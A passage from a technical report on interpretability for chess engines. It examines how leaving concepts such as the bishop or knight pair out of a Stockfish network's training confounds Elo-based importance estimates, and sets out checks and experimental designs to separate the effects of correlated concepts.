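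Deleting examples can also miss a concept's importance entirely. Suppose we delete every example in which X₁ is greater than 1 from the earlier two-variable data. The remaining examples follow the same rule, so a linear model still finds a weight of 1 for each variable, and with enough data it predicts the deleted cases as well as before. By this measure, large values of X₁ have no importance. Exclusion measures how far the excluded cases depart from what the model would extrapolate from the rest, which can be very different from how much they matter.

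Pálsson and Björnsson's piece values fit this description well. Leaving promoted pawns aside, one side can have more knights than the other in three ways: two against one, two against none, or one against none. Excluding "only one side has a knight pair" removes the first two, so the restricted agent has no direct evidence of a second knight's value and has to extrapolate from the first. It overvalued the second knight, while the agent trained without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop. These errors would be expected if two bishops are worth more than twice one bishop, as chess writers say, and two knights less than twice one knight.

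The agent trained without the rook pair extrapolated about the right value for the second rook, close to the other agents' values, but still finished 11.7 points behind the regular agent. The loss must therefore come from something other than an error in that value. It could come from how two rooks cooperate in particular positions, which an average value doesn't capture, or from damage to other concepts.

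### An intervention with a fat hand

So far, this report has used "confounding" to mean that a concept gets credit for damage to other concepts. Statistics textbooks usually use the word more narrowly. If coffee drinkers have more heart disease partly because many of them smoke, smoking is a confounder because it affects both who drinks coffee and who gets heart disease. The standard remedy is an experiment in which the researcher randomly assigns people to drink coffee or not, so that smoking can no longer affect who drinks it.

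Pálsson and Björnsson ran an experiment in which they chose the filter each agent trained with, and no outside factor influenced both that choice and the agent's playing strength. Apart from luck in training and in the games, the filter for the queen concept caused the 31.6-point loss. The error arises only if we attribute that loss to the absence of the queen concept. Assigning the filters at random would not prevent this error, because each filter would still remove the same positions.

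Researchers who study causality call this a fat-hand intervention because it changes other variables along with the one it targets. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, use the term for an intervention that affects the outcome along two or more causal paths. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's definition, under which a proper intervention on X affects the outcome only through X. Excluding A fails that condition. The Elo rating can fall because the network doesn't learn about A, but also because it learns less about B and because the variety of the data and the mix of phases change.

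*Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (2024) models a fat hand as random. An action on a variable always changes that variable and also changes each of its neighbours with a fixed probability, which the simulations set to 0.5 or 0.9. If the action is repeated often enough, it will sometimes leave the neighbours unchanged, and comparing the different outcomes helps to separate the variables' effects. A filter, however, removes the same 80,000 examples of B in every run, so repeating the experiment only gives a more precise value for the same mixture of effects. But anyone with the training data can count the examples of B that were removed.

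The usual advice is to make the intervention as narrow as possible. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), which concerns tests of reasoning in AI models, considers a task in which the researcher changes the spatial relation between some objects along with their number, identity and layout. If the model then behaves differently, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. The paper recommends changing only the relation where possible and specifying what changes and what stays the same. The corresponding step for an exclusion would be to publish, with each Elo drop, a list of other concepts and the share of examples each one lost.

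### Concepts that cannot come apart

A narrower filter is only possible if the concepts sometimes occur separately, and some pairs don't. In the invented example, 40,000 positions have B without A, and a researcher could use them to make up for the lost examples of B.

In the simplest case, one concept lies wholly within another. Whenever only one side has a knight pair, the two sides have unequal numbers of knights, but the numbers are also unequal when one side has a single knight and the other has none. Excluding the broad concept, unequal numbers of knights, removes every example of the narrow one, so the model loses the full effect of both. Excluding the narrow concept loses its full effect but only part of the broad one's. Under the assumptions of the invented example, the broad concept can therefore never rank below the narrow one, even if only the narrow one has an effect of its own.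 This is a reason to be wary of comparing Elo drops for concepts of very different breadth.

It is also impossible to build a training set that shows B's own effect, because it would have to include positions with A but without B, and no such position exists. A researcher can exclude positions with unequal numbers of knights but no knight pair on only one side, which are mostly positions with one knight against none. But that experiment measures the importance of a different concept.

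If two concepts hold in exactly the same positions of the training set, their filters are identical and so are the resulting networks. In a later paper, *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman discuss the equivalent case of a variable that correlates perfectly with the others, and conclude that the data cannot determine its importance. LOCO simply returns a different quantity as the correlation grows, and they prefer a measure that makes the problem obvious by giving an infinitely wide margin of error.

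The example from McGrath and colleagues, in which a queen shields its king, is harder to classify. Any edit to the position also changes at least one other concept. Moving the queen off the line to save it puts the king in check, while replacing it with a knight avoids the check but changes the material on the board.

Exclusion doesn't edit positions, so it avoids this particular problem. A filter can discard every position in which a queen can be captured and still leave many checks in the data, because most checks have nothing to do with a pinned queen. Under the rules of chess, checks and capturable queens overlap somewhat, and that overlap can be counted. But "a queen is pinned to its king" is also a concept, and the piece that pins a queen can nearly always capture it. The filter would therefore remove almost every example from which a model could learn about pinned queens.

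Baumgartner and Gebharter regard an unavoidable fat hand as informative. Their main example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Anything that makes the leaves fold also changes something in the cells at their base, because the folding consists of what those cells do. If every attempt to change one thing also changes another, this is evidence that the second is part of the first and doesn't merely occur with it. Nested chess concepts are similar in that no filter can separate them. A better experiment could separate the bishop pair from the knight pair, however, because although they often arise from the same exchange, later exchanges can remove one and leave the other.

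### When a concept has an effect of its own

The invented example gave the own effects as 10 and 18 points. A real concept may not have such a number, and whether it does depends partly on how the experimenter removes the concept.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain the problem with a hypothetical example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol is made up of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In their example, a patient can have a medium total with high LDL and low HDL, which gives an 80% probability of heart disease, or with low LDL and high HDL, which gives 10%. Their figures imply a probability of about 48% for the whole population. Bringing total cholesterol to a medium level therefore has no single effect on heart disease, because it could raise the risk by about two thirds or cut it to about a fifth of that level. A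 randomised trial would still return one number, which would depend on the diet or drug the doctors used, and the trial would not reveal that another treatment might have given the opposite result.

"Train the network without A" is ambiguous in the same way. Pálsson and Björnsson refilled each batch with whatever came next in the file. They could also have chosen positions that kept the number of examples of B constant, or the mix of game phases. None of the resulting agents would have seen A, but their Elo drops might differ. Spirtes and Scheines call an effect determinate if every way of bringing about the change leads to the same result. By that standard, A has a determinate effect if all these agents are about equally strong. If they are not, an Elo drop is incomplete without a description of the filter and the refilling.

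Economists have a similar debate about causes that nobody can change directly. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) argues that it helps to name a specific manipulation. The effect of obesity, for instance, may depend on whether people lose weight through exercise, diet or surgery. The paper also cites a study of orchestras that held auditions behind a curtain. The researchers could not change a musician's sex, but the curtain hid it from the judges, and the effect of hiding it is clearly defined. The equivalent for a chess network would be to hide a concept from it after training. This is a different manipulation from excluding the concept during training, and there is no reason to expect the two to give the same number.

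One could also define a concept's own effect by comparison with a world in which the concepts are independent, as Verdinelli and Wasserman do for variables. Their modified measure estimates how much dropping X₁ would worsen predictions if X₁ had the same distribution as before but no connection with X₂. In the example above, the measure equals 1 at any correlation short of perfect, but its margin of error is much larger. At a high correlation there are few or no cases in which X₁ is high and X₂ is low, so the estimate for such cases relies on extrapolation. For chess, the definition works when both concepts can occur without each other, even if they seldom do. It fails for nested concepts, because independence would require positions that the definitions rule out.

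How the loss is credited also depends on how the concept is defined. For Pálsson and Björnsson, the queen concept matters because a player has to judge a queen against other pieces. If that judgement is the concept, a network that can no longer judge two rooks against a queen has lost part of the concept, and the lost points belong to the own effect. If the concept is only the rule that the filter applies, "only one side has a queen", the same points could count as damage to what the network has learned about rooks. No experiment can settle which definition is right, so a researcher has to choose one before measuring an own effect, by listing the other concepts that the network should still learn as well as before.

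## How to detect that other concepts were damaged

After listing the concepts that an exclusion should not affect, a researcher can check in seven ways whether it affected them. The first five need only the training data and networks that are already trained. The last two require training new networks, which takes much more compute. The knight pair is a good test case because part of the 10-point Elo drop from excluding it may come from losing examples of the bishop pair.

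### Counting the overlaps

The cheapest check is a table showing how many examples of every other concept disappear with the excluded one. A program applies all the rules to a sample of training positions and counts. With invented numbers, part of such a table might look like this:

| Excluded concept (share of all positions) | Queen examples lost | Bishop-pair examples lost | Knight-pair examples lost |
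|---|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen (6%) | 100% | 20% | 19% |
| Only one side has a bishop pair (10%) | 33% | 100% | 63% |
| Only one side has a knight pair (8%) | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares (12%) | 10% | 12% | 12% |

Each overlap should be compared with the share in brackets. Leaving out 8% of positions at random would remove about 8% of the examples of every concept, whereas excluding the knight pair removes 50% of the bishop-pair examples. An overlap far above the excluded concept's own share is the warning sign. Because the loader refills its batches, the amount of training on the other concept changes by the factor

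(1 − overlap) / (1 − share of positions removed)

which here is 0.50/0.92 = 0.54. The restricted agent trains on bishop-pair positions about half as much as the regular agent does.

The positions must come from the Leela training file, after the standard filters, not from the human games that Pálsson and Björnsson used for their probes. A small sample is enough. Pálsson and Björnsson computed their concepts on 100,000 random Leela positions for *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. If 10% of those positions have a bishop pair on only one side, the sample is large enough to estimate how often that concept overlaps with others to within about one percentage point.

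The table should cover more than the six excluded concepts. Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation has 13 components, including king safety, passed pawns and mobility. The same paper adds simple rules for isolated pawns, connected rooks and control of open files. A component that returns a number needs a threshold to become a yes/no concept.

It is also worth checking that the filter removed what it should. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes filters that remove sentences that directly show a grammatical pattern, 0.22% of the corpus in one case and 0.067% in another. The filters deliberately remove some harmless sentences as well, to be sure of catching the pattern. The researchers then read 1,000 of the remaining sentences that contained possible triggers for each pattern. A filter for a chess rule is worth checking too, because its code can have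 bugs even though the rule has no borderline cases. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models to predict the next move, using games in which nobody gives check. They replayed the whole training stream with a standard chess library and found no position in check.

A large overlap doesn't prove damage, since the remaining examples may be enough to learn from. Low overlaps are more informative, because they mean the filter removed few extra examples of any listed concept. But the table can't show damage to a concept that nobody has written a rule for.

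### Piece values

Pálsson and Björnsson compared the agents' piece values with a linear surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the network's scores:

f(x) ≈ w_P·ΔP + w_N·ΔN + w_B·ΔB + w_R·ΔR + w_Q·ΔQ

f(x) is the network's score for position x, and ΔP to ΔQ are the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The fit finds the weights w that best reproduce the scores over many positions. The ratio w_Q/w_P is the value of a queen in pawns.

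The changes that Pálsson and Björnsson found all concern the pieces that the filter targeted. The second bishop lost value in the agent trained without the bishop pair, the second knight gained value in the agent trained without the knight pair, and the queen lost value in the agent trained without the queen concept. (The formula has only one weight for all bishops, so a separate value for the second bishop requires an extra term or a fit to selected positions. Pálsson and Björnsson don't explain which they used.) A sign of confounding would be a change in the value of some other piece, such as a lower value for the second bishop in the agent trained without the knight pair.

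Because the values are ratios to the pawn's weight, a change in that weight can look like a change in every other piece. If an exclusion raised the pawn's weight by 6%, the queen would appear to lose half a pawn and a rook 0.3. A loss is therefore evidence about a piece only if it is specific to that piece. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) found that minimising squared errors gave slightly lower piece values than minimising absolute errors, so all agents need the same fitting method.

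The check covers only material because the formula contains nothing else. Two positions with the same pieces get the same estimate, even if a king is exposed in one and safe in the other. If an exclusion made the network worse at judging exposed kings, the new errors would mostly end up in the part of the scores that the formula doesn't explain. That part is probably large, since all 13 components of Stockfish 14.1's hand-written evaluation together explained less than half of the variation in its network's scores.

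A researcher can extend the formula with other concepts. In the same paper, a surrogate with terms for pawn structure, rook placement and minor-piece pairs indicated that the network favours the bishop pair, connected rooks and control of an open file. Fitting it to each restricted agent would show whether the agent trained without the knight pair also gives less weight to the bishop pair. However, when two terms are correlated, the fit can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. Pálsson and Björnsson left out the material and imbalance components for a related reason, since these duplicated other terms.

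Another option is to value pieces one position at a time. *PAWN* (2026) defines a piece's value as the change in the engine's evaluation when that piece is taken off the board. Averaging this value over positions with a bishop pair, separately for each agent, could reveal damage that an overall average hides. But removing one piece can change what the others are worth, and *PAWN* acknowledges that its definition ignores these interactions. This is a serious limitation for pairs, because they matter for how the two pieces work together.

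### Probes for the concepts that stayed in

Pálsson and Björnsson probed each restricted agent only for the concept it had never trained on. With six restricted agents and six concepts, that leaves 30 combinations untested, such as probing for the bishop pair in the agent trained without the knight pair. Testing them doesn't require training another chess network.

Their results give some reason to expect this to be useful. Across the six concepts, the Elo drop had a correlation of 0.73 with the accuracy of a neural-network probe on the regular agent, and 0.92 with the fall in that accuracy from the regular to the restricted agent. A probe therefore seems able to detect the effect of losing examples, although six points are few and the Elo drops themselves may be confounded.

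If the probe for the bishop pair is clearly less accurate in the agent trained without the knight pair than in the regular one, the exclusion has probably damaged the bishop-pair concept too. The probe should be trained and tested only on positions without the knight-pair concept. Otherwise it could rely on the knight pair to predict the bishop pair, and its accuracy would fall only because the network no longer encodes the knight pair well.

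Material concepts are a hard case because a probe can read them almost directly from the input. Lovering, Forde and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hex. They moved every cell to a random new place, using the same rearrangement for every board, which kept the information but made the patterns meaningless in Hex. They then subtracted a probe's accuracy on shuffled boards from its accuracy on normal ones. Two patterns along the edge of the board were so easy to detect either way that little difference remained. The bishop pair would probably behave the same way in chess, because shuffling the squares doesn't change how many bishops there are.

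Even if the probe's accuracy is unchanged, the damage may be in how the network uses the concept or in layers deeper than those probed. Pálsson and Björnsson probed no further than the second layer, to avoid the complications of the eight sub-networks.

### Test positions

Behavioural tests directly check whether an agent uses a concept by putting it in a situation where it needs that concept. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their own two edges of the board wins. A bridge is a basic pattern of two pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

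To test whether the program could use a bridge, Lovering and colleagues built boards in four steps:

1. They placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board.
2. They connected it to the player's edges, so that completing the bridge wins the game.
3. They connected the opponent's pieces up to the same spot, so that failing to complete it loses.
4. They added random pieces until the position was one that the rules allow.

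The opponent then fills one of the two cells, and the program passes if it responds correctly and wins. The test used 100 boards per concept and three random seeds. For cells that can no longer affect the result, the test was instead whether the program avoided filling them during the rest of a game. The program failed about a quarter of these tests.

The third step matters because the program plays to win, regardless of how many moves it takes. On boards where the opponent posed no immediate threat, it passed less often, sometimes because it took a longer route to victory. A chess engine that is far ahead can also have many winning moves, so a test position needs exactly one move that keeps the win. Tablebases give the correct result of every move in endgames with few pieces, but other positions require a much deeper search to check the moves.

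Stockfish's search could also hide damage to its network by finding the right move anyway. Lovering and colleagues found that the Hex program passed the tests earlier in training with search than with its network alone. Running the tests with almost no search would expose the damage, and repeating them at depth 14 would show how much of it still matters in the matches.

To check for confounding, one would test the agent trained without the knight pair on positions built to have the bishop pair but not the knight pair. If it fails clearly more often than the regular agent, it has become worse at something the filter wasn't meant to affect. One hundred positions are too few to detect small effects, because a pass rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

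Marosi and Antal tested their chess models with pairs of positions. In each pair, the same piece has the same two quiet moves on both boards, but each move is legal on only one board and leaves the king in check on the other. A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the legal move on both boards, so a model that always prefers the same move gets none right. Models trained on games without any checks got 65% to 78% of pairs right, depending on their size, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained normally. A similar test for the bishop pair could use two positions where the same trade of a bishop for a knight is good in one and bad in the other.

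The choice of test can change the conclusion. Marosi and Antal also trained a model on complete games but gave it no feedback on replies to check. In positions with a check, it put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for the normal model. But its most probable legal reply matched the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance. The first result suggests that the model had barely learned to answer a check, while the second suggests that it had learned most of what matters for choosing among the legal replies.

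Passing a concept's tests is also weak evidence that the concept is intact. Lovering and colleagues point out that a program could pass all their Hex tests for connecting patterns by following the general rule of stopping an opponent who is about to win. The test positions are artificial too, so an agent may pass and still misjudge the concept in ordinary games.

### Where the errors grow

A broader check uses ordinary positions and locates the restricted agent's new mistakes. With A for the excluded concept and B for a companion (a concept that often occurs with it), the researcher sorts positions into four groups: both concepts, only A, only B, and neither. For each group, the quantity of interest is

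error growth = (average error of the restricted agent) − (average error of the regular agent)

The error is how far a score is from a trusted score, such as one from a deep search by the official Stockfish. Scores should first be converted into expected points per game, so that an error of one pawn counts for little when a side is already ahead by ten pawns.

The exclusion was meant to increase errors in positions that contain only A. If errors also increase in positions that contain only B, the exclusion has damaged B too, because these positions don't contain A. An increase in positions that contain both could come from damage to either concept. Multiplying each group's increase by its share of all positions shows how much that group matters. The share should be measured in games the agents play, because errors in positions that never arise can't lower Elo.

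Researchers who filter the training text of language models make similar comparisons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed medical text and aimed to preserve the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology, which corresponds to B here. If they had measured only general ability, they could have missed damage to its knowledge of biology, the closest subject.

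*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a weak and a strict filter for biology. The strict one removed more text from adjacent subjects and did disproportionate harm to the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Even so, both filtered models ended training with lower error on the remaining subjects than the unfiltered model, because they had spent more of their training on them. An average over everything outside the excluded subject can therefore improve while performance on a closely related subject gets worse. The same could happen in chess, since the loader refills its batches.

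Filtering out one subject can do very little damage to others that have little in common with it. Marosi and Antal filtered astronomy, the programming language Rust and Chinese out of web text, in various combinations. They measured delays in learning as differences in the model's general prediction error, in units called nats. In a model with a billion parameters, the filters delayed the learning of astronomy by 0.62 nats, Rust by 0.97 and Chinese by 0.29. In smaller models, the average effect of a filter on the other two subjects was at most 0.03 nats.

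If errors grow in the group with neither concept, this can signal damage to correlated concepts that nobody listed. Reading the positions with the largest errors may reveal what they have in common. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) picked out positions in which Stockfish's network and its hand-written evaluation disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. They went through these positions by hand and found that the network was better at judging threats such as forks and attacks on the king. The same procedure would work with a regular and a restricted agent.

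The check can't measure how much the errors lower the agent's Elo. A large misjudgement has no effect if the agent would have played the same move without it, and search corrects some of the other misjudgements.

### Placebo exclusions

Some of the damage found so far might come from losing training data of any kind. Influence functions could test this without new training, because they estimate how a finished model would change without a given example. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked these estimates against language models that they had trained with and without a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The examples with high scores were relevant on average but didn't always contain the pattern or fact, so retraining is still the more reliable test. The researchers warn that an example can score highly because of a feature that merely occurs alongside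 the pattern or fact, which is the same problem that excluding a concept from training has.

A placebo exclusion leaves out as many positions as the real filter does, chosen without regard to the concept. To match the game phase, the researcher counts how many positions the real filter removes from each of the eight piece-count groups, and removes the same number from each at random. In terms of the earlier sum for the Elo drop, subtracting the placebo's drop leaves

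drop(A) − drop(placebo) = own effect + extra damage to overlapping concepts − substitution

Comparing the real exclusion with the placebo cancels out the effects of losing data and shifting the mix of game phases. Any extra damage comes from overlaps larger than the placebo's. If the placebo causes nearly as large a drop as the real exclusion, the concept has little to do with the result. If the placebo's drop is close to zero, confounding is still possible, because the placebo doesn't remove an unusual number of bishop pairs.

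In published placebo tests, the harm from losing data varies a great deal. Marosi and Antal withheld feedback on 90% of the positions with a check, which make up about 7% of all positions, and the model learned to answer checks much later. Withholding the same amount of feedback at random did not change when it learned this. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) tested ways to remove mislabelled examples from the small text corpus TERRa. One method discarded more than a third of the training examples, and accuracy (on the F1 scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.013. Accuracy was 0.135 higher than after a random removal of the same size, so random removal alone must have lowered it by about 0.12.

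Each exclusion needs a placebo of the same size, since exclusions can vary widely in size even within one project. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) removed different sets of sentences in five experiments to find out where a language model learns the English construction "let alone", and the sets ranged from 2,312 sentences to about 180,000.

The five-pawn concept is a weak placebo for this reason. The filters for the six concepts remove different numbers of positions, so a single placebo can't match them all in size. It also doesn't match their overlap with other concepts. If five pawns on dark squares have little to do with the other concepts, this filter removes about the same share of each of them, as in the last row of the invented table. The filter for the knight pair, however, may remove half of all bishop-pair examples. The small drop of 1.8 points therefore suggests that removing ordinary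 positions does little harm, but removing positions rich in other concepts could still do more. Pawns on dark squares can also block a bishop that moves on those squares, so the concept may not be entirely irrelevant.

Placebos can also show how much a network learns about a concept from related positions. Marosi and Antal estimated how much of their model's skill at answering checks came from the rest of the training data. This contribution fell by 63% when they withheld feedback on related positions, in which nobody is in check but a careless move would expose the king. When they instead withheld feedback on random sets with 29% and 16% of all positions, it fell by 33% and 19%, roughly in proportion to the size of each set. With only two training runs per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the related positions clearly mattered more than either random set. This is direct evidence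 of substitution in a chess model, though the model predicts moves and doesn't search.

One placebo network isn't enough. If the ratings of identically trained networks vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, as assumed earlier, and there are eight networks of each kind, the margin of error for the difference between the real exclusion and the placebo is

1.96 · 5 · √(1/8 + 1/8) = 4.9 points

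plus a little for luck in the games. Sixteen networks would take eight days on one graphics card. Starting each pair from the same random weights, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, removes one source of chance differences.

### Partial exclusions

The check that takes the most compute repeats the exclusion with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the positions that have the concept. It relies on the fact that, at 100%, the only concepts that lose all their examples are the excluded concept and any that never occur without it.

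The earlier invented example shows what to look for. With the same numbers of positions, own effects of 10 points for A and 18 for B, and the learning curve n/(n + 10,000), the drops are:

| Share of A excluded | Loss from A itself | Loss from damage to B | Elo drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 2.4 | 12.4 |

Almost 80% of the loss from A appears in the last step, when the filter removes the final examples of A. The damage to B builds up more evenly, because B still has 40,000 examples at the end. A late jump therefore suggests that most of the drop comes from something the filter removes completely, and an even rise suggests damage to concepts that it removes only in part. But if the network needed far more examples to learn either concept, both losses would rise evenly and the test couldn't tell them apart.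 A concept that almost always occurs with A would also produce a late jump.

Marosi and Antal found a curve of the first kind for answering checks. With f for the fraction of feedback that a model kept, the delay in reaching a fixed level of skill was about

0.77 · (1 − f^0.28) nats

This gives 0.06 nats when 25% of the feedback is missing, 0.14 at 50%, 0.25 at 75% and 0.37 at 90%. Models that received no feedback on checks fell short of that level. If Stockfish's network learns in a similar way, excluding half of the positions with a concept would lower Elo only slightly, and the loss would be hard to distinguish from zero in a match. Comparing 75% with 100% would then be most useful.

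The same positions must be dropped on every pass through the data. Stockfish's loader reads its file in a loop, so if it skipped a random half of the positions each time, the network would eventually train on nearly all of them. Marosi and Antal computed a fixed number from each position's place in the data and kept the position's feedback only if that number was below f. This also means that any feedback missing when 25% is removed is still missing when 50% is removed, so the experiments form a series.

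### A verdict on the knight pair

Suppose a researcher ran all seven checks on the knight pair, with the bishop pair as the suspected companion, and got the following results, which are invented. As in the overlap table, 5% of positions have both concepts, 3% have only the knight-pair concept, and 5% have only the bishop-pair concept. The researcher measured error growth relative to the placebo agents, in hundredths of a point per game.

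| Check | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 50% of bishop-pair examples lost, against 8% by chance | Damage is possible |
| Piece values | Second knight 0.3 pawns too high, second bishop unchanged | No sign of damage to the bishop pair |
| Probe for the bishop pair | 91% in the regular agent, 90% in the restricted agent | The information is still there |
| 400 bishop-pair test positions, almost no search | Regular agent passes 81%, placebo 80%, restricted 70% | The agent uses the bishop pair less well |
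| Error growth | Both concepts 2.0, only knight pair 1.2, only bishop pair 0.8, neither 0 | Damage to both concepts |
| Placebo, eight networks of each kind | Drop of 10.0 points, placebo 1.5, difference 8.5 (±5) | Loss of data explains little |
| Partial exclusion | Drops of 1.5, 3, 6 and 10 points (each ±5) | Too imprecise to show a late jump |

Excluding the knight pair from training also damaged the agent's concept of the bishop pair. Piece values and the probe didn't reveal this damage, but the restricted agent fails more test positions than the placebo agents, and its errors grow even in positions without the knight pair. Weighted by frequency, those positions account for 23% of the error growth, and positions with only the knight pair account for 20%. The other 57% occurs in positions with both pairs, where the cause is unclear.

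If each error lowers Elo by the same amount in every group, damage to the bishop pair would explain 1.9 to 6.8 of the 8.5 points that remain after subtracting the placebo. The other 1.7 to 6.6 points would be due to the knight pair. Neither range accounts for the margin of error or any substitution. The knight pair probably has some importance of its own, but the researcher shouldn't report it as 10 points, or rank the knight pair above a concept whose own effect is known to be 7.

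## How to separate the effects of correlated concepts

In the invented results for the knight pair, the seven checks detected damage to the bishop pair but left the knight pair's own effect uncertain, between 1.7 and 6.6 points. Narrowing such a range requires more training runs, designed so that the two concepts are no longer removed together or so that a calculation can correct for their overlap. We can compare these designs using the example with concepts A and B, where we know that the concepts' own effects are 10 and 18 points. Excluding each concept separately overstates these effects as 22 and 26 points.

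### Balanced exclusion

The million positions in the example fall into four groups:

| | With B | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| With A | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Without A | 40,000 | 860,000 |

Excluding A deletes the top row, which leaves only 40,000 positions with B and cuts B's share of the training data from 12% to 4.4%. A balanced exclusion deletes the same row but gives each of those 40,000 positions three times the usual weight, so they count as 120,000 out of 980,000, or 12.2%. The agent still never trains on A, but B makes up about the same share of its training as before.

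Stockfish's training program would need only a small change to give some positions more weight. Pálsson set its random filter to 3, so the loader skips three positions on average for each one it uses. To triple the weight of B, the loader would keep three in four positions with B and one in four of the rest.

The weight matters because a network as small as Stockfish's can't fit every kind of position well. Training lowers the average error, so it makes scores for common positions more accurate even when that makes scores for rare ones less accurate. Restoring B's old share removes this source of damage.

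But with weighting, the network only trains on the same 40,000 positions three times as often, and it may learn little from the repeats. If it learns as much from a repeat as from a new position, the drop for A falls from 22 points to the correct 10. If it learns nothing from repeats, the drop stays at 22, or at 12.4 with the learning curve n/(n + 10,000).

Some evidence from language suggests that variety matters. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, trained small language models on 100 million words of English and tested them on a rare construction, "a beautiful five days". They split the 2,448 examples in the text into two roughly equal halves, one with many different adjectives, numerals and nouns, and one that repeated the same words. The models trained on the varied half gave higher scores to examples they had never seen. Variety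 in the numerals alone made little difference. So 40,000 positions with a threefold weight probably can't fully replace 120,000 different ones.

We
ights can also change how common other concepts are in the training data. If most positions with B alone are endgames, tripling their weight shifts the training towards endgames. Survey statisticians' standard remedy is to adjust the weights until the sample matches the population in age, sex and region at once. A researcher could do the same with the eight piece-count groups and every concept in the overlap table.

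B needs a weight of 1/(1 − overlap), where the overlap is the fraction of positions with B that also have A. Here the overlap is two thirds, so the weight is 3. Excluding B and restoring A would take a weight of 5, because only 20,000 positions have A without B. If 99% of the positions with B also had A, the weight would be 100, and everything the network learned directly about B would come from 1,200 positions.

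### Joint exclusion and Shapley values

Another option is to keep the plain filters and train one more agent, without A and without B. In the example, this agent is 28 points weaker than the regular one.

Excluding B lowers the score by only 28 − 22 = 6 more points if A is already missing, and excluding A lowers it by 2 more if B is already missing. These figures underestimate each concept's own effect, because few of its examples are left to remove by then. The 2 points, for instance, are the effect of removing only the last 20% of A's examples. A's own effect is therefore between 2 and 22 points and B's between 6 and 26, provided that no substitution takes place.

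The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members, which researchers now use widely to explain machine-learning models. The members join one at a time, and each gets the average, over all possible orders, of what he or she adds on joining. Two concepts have only two orders, so the Shapley values are

A: (22 + 2)/2 = 12
B: (26 + 6)/2 = 16

They add up to 28, the drop from excluding both, so no points count twice. For n concepts, the value of concept i is

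Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (drop(S and i) − drop(S))

where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts, |S| is the number of concepts in S, and drop(S) is the Elo drop from excluding all of them together.

But Shapley's formula gives 12 and 16, while the concepts' own effects are 10 and 18. The correct deductions for damage to the other concept would be 12 points from A's drop and 8 from B's. The formula deducts half their sum, 10 points, from each drop. The error is half the difference between the two damages, so it is zero only if they are equal. The formula can also give credit to a concept that has no importance. If A's own effect were zero, excluding A, B and both would cause drops of 12, 18 and 18 points, and A would still get (12 + 0)/2 = 6 points.

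The formula works better when the researcher can remove things one at a time. Spinnato's *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* applies it to the pieces in a single position, without retraining. In one position, White has two rooks against Black's queen, and the engine gives White a 50% chance of winning. Removing one rook lowers the chance to 28%. Without the queen, White has a 98% chance with one rook, and the second adds almost nothing. Averaged over every order of removing the pieces, each rook adds 28 percentage points and the queen subtracts 56. Each value measures the effect of a single piece, because removing a rook leaves the queen in place. In the A/B example, the training filter for A also removes examples of B, so the values measure the effects of the filters rather than the concepts.

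The joint exclusion is informative even without Shapley values. The quantity to look at is the measure from *iLOCO* with its sign reversed:

drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B) = 28 − 22 − 26 = −20

Overlap makes this number negative, and substitution makes it positive. If the network can use either A or B in place of the other, excluding just one seems to do almost no harm, and only excluding both shows how much they matter together. The two effects can cancel, so a result near zero doesn't prove that the concepts are unrelated.

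### Solving for the own effects

With the overlaps from the training file, the own effects can be calculated from the single exclusions alone. Let a and b be the own effects of A and B, p the share of B's examples that vanish with A (two thirds), and q the share of A's examples that vanish with B (80%). If the harm to a concept is proportional to the examples it loses, then

drop(A) = a + p·b
drop(B) = q·a + b

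and the solution is

a = (drop(A) − p·drop(B)) / (1 − p·q) = (22 − 17.3)/0.467 = 10
b = (drop(B) − q·drop(A)) / (1 − p·q) = (26 − 17.6)/0.467 = 18

These are the correct values. However, the division by 0.467 also enlarges every error. Suppose each drop has a margin of error of 3.5 points, about the same as in Pálsson and Björnsson's matches. The margin for a is then

3.5 · √(1 + p²) / (1 − p·q) = 9.0

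and the margin for b, with q in place of p under the root, is 9.6. The researcher would have to report 10 ± 9 for A and 18 ± 10 for B. The difference between them would be 8 ± 18, so even their order would be uncertain. Their sum, on the other hand, would be 28 ± 3. The experiments determine quite well what the two concepts are worth together and say little about how to divide it.

The closer the overlaps come to 1, the worse this gets. The following table assumes that the overlap is the same in both directions:

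| Overlap | Margin of error for each own effect | Games per match to bring it back to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 20,000 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 114,000 |
| 0.9 | 24.8 | 451,000 |
| 0.99 | 247 | 45 million |

Playing more games doesn't reduce the random variation from training, and solving the equations amplifies that variation just as much. If the overlap is exactly 1, the two equations are identical, and any pair of values with the right sum solves them.

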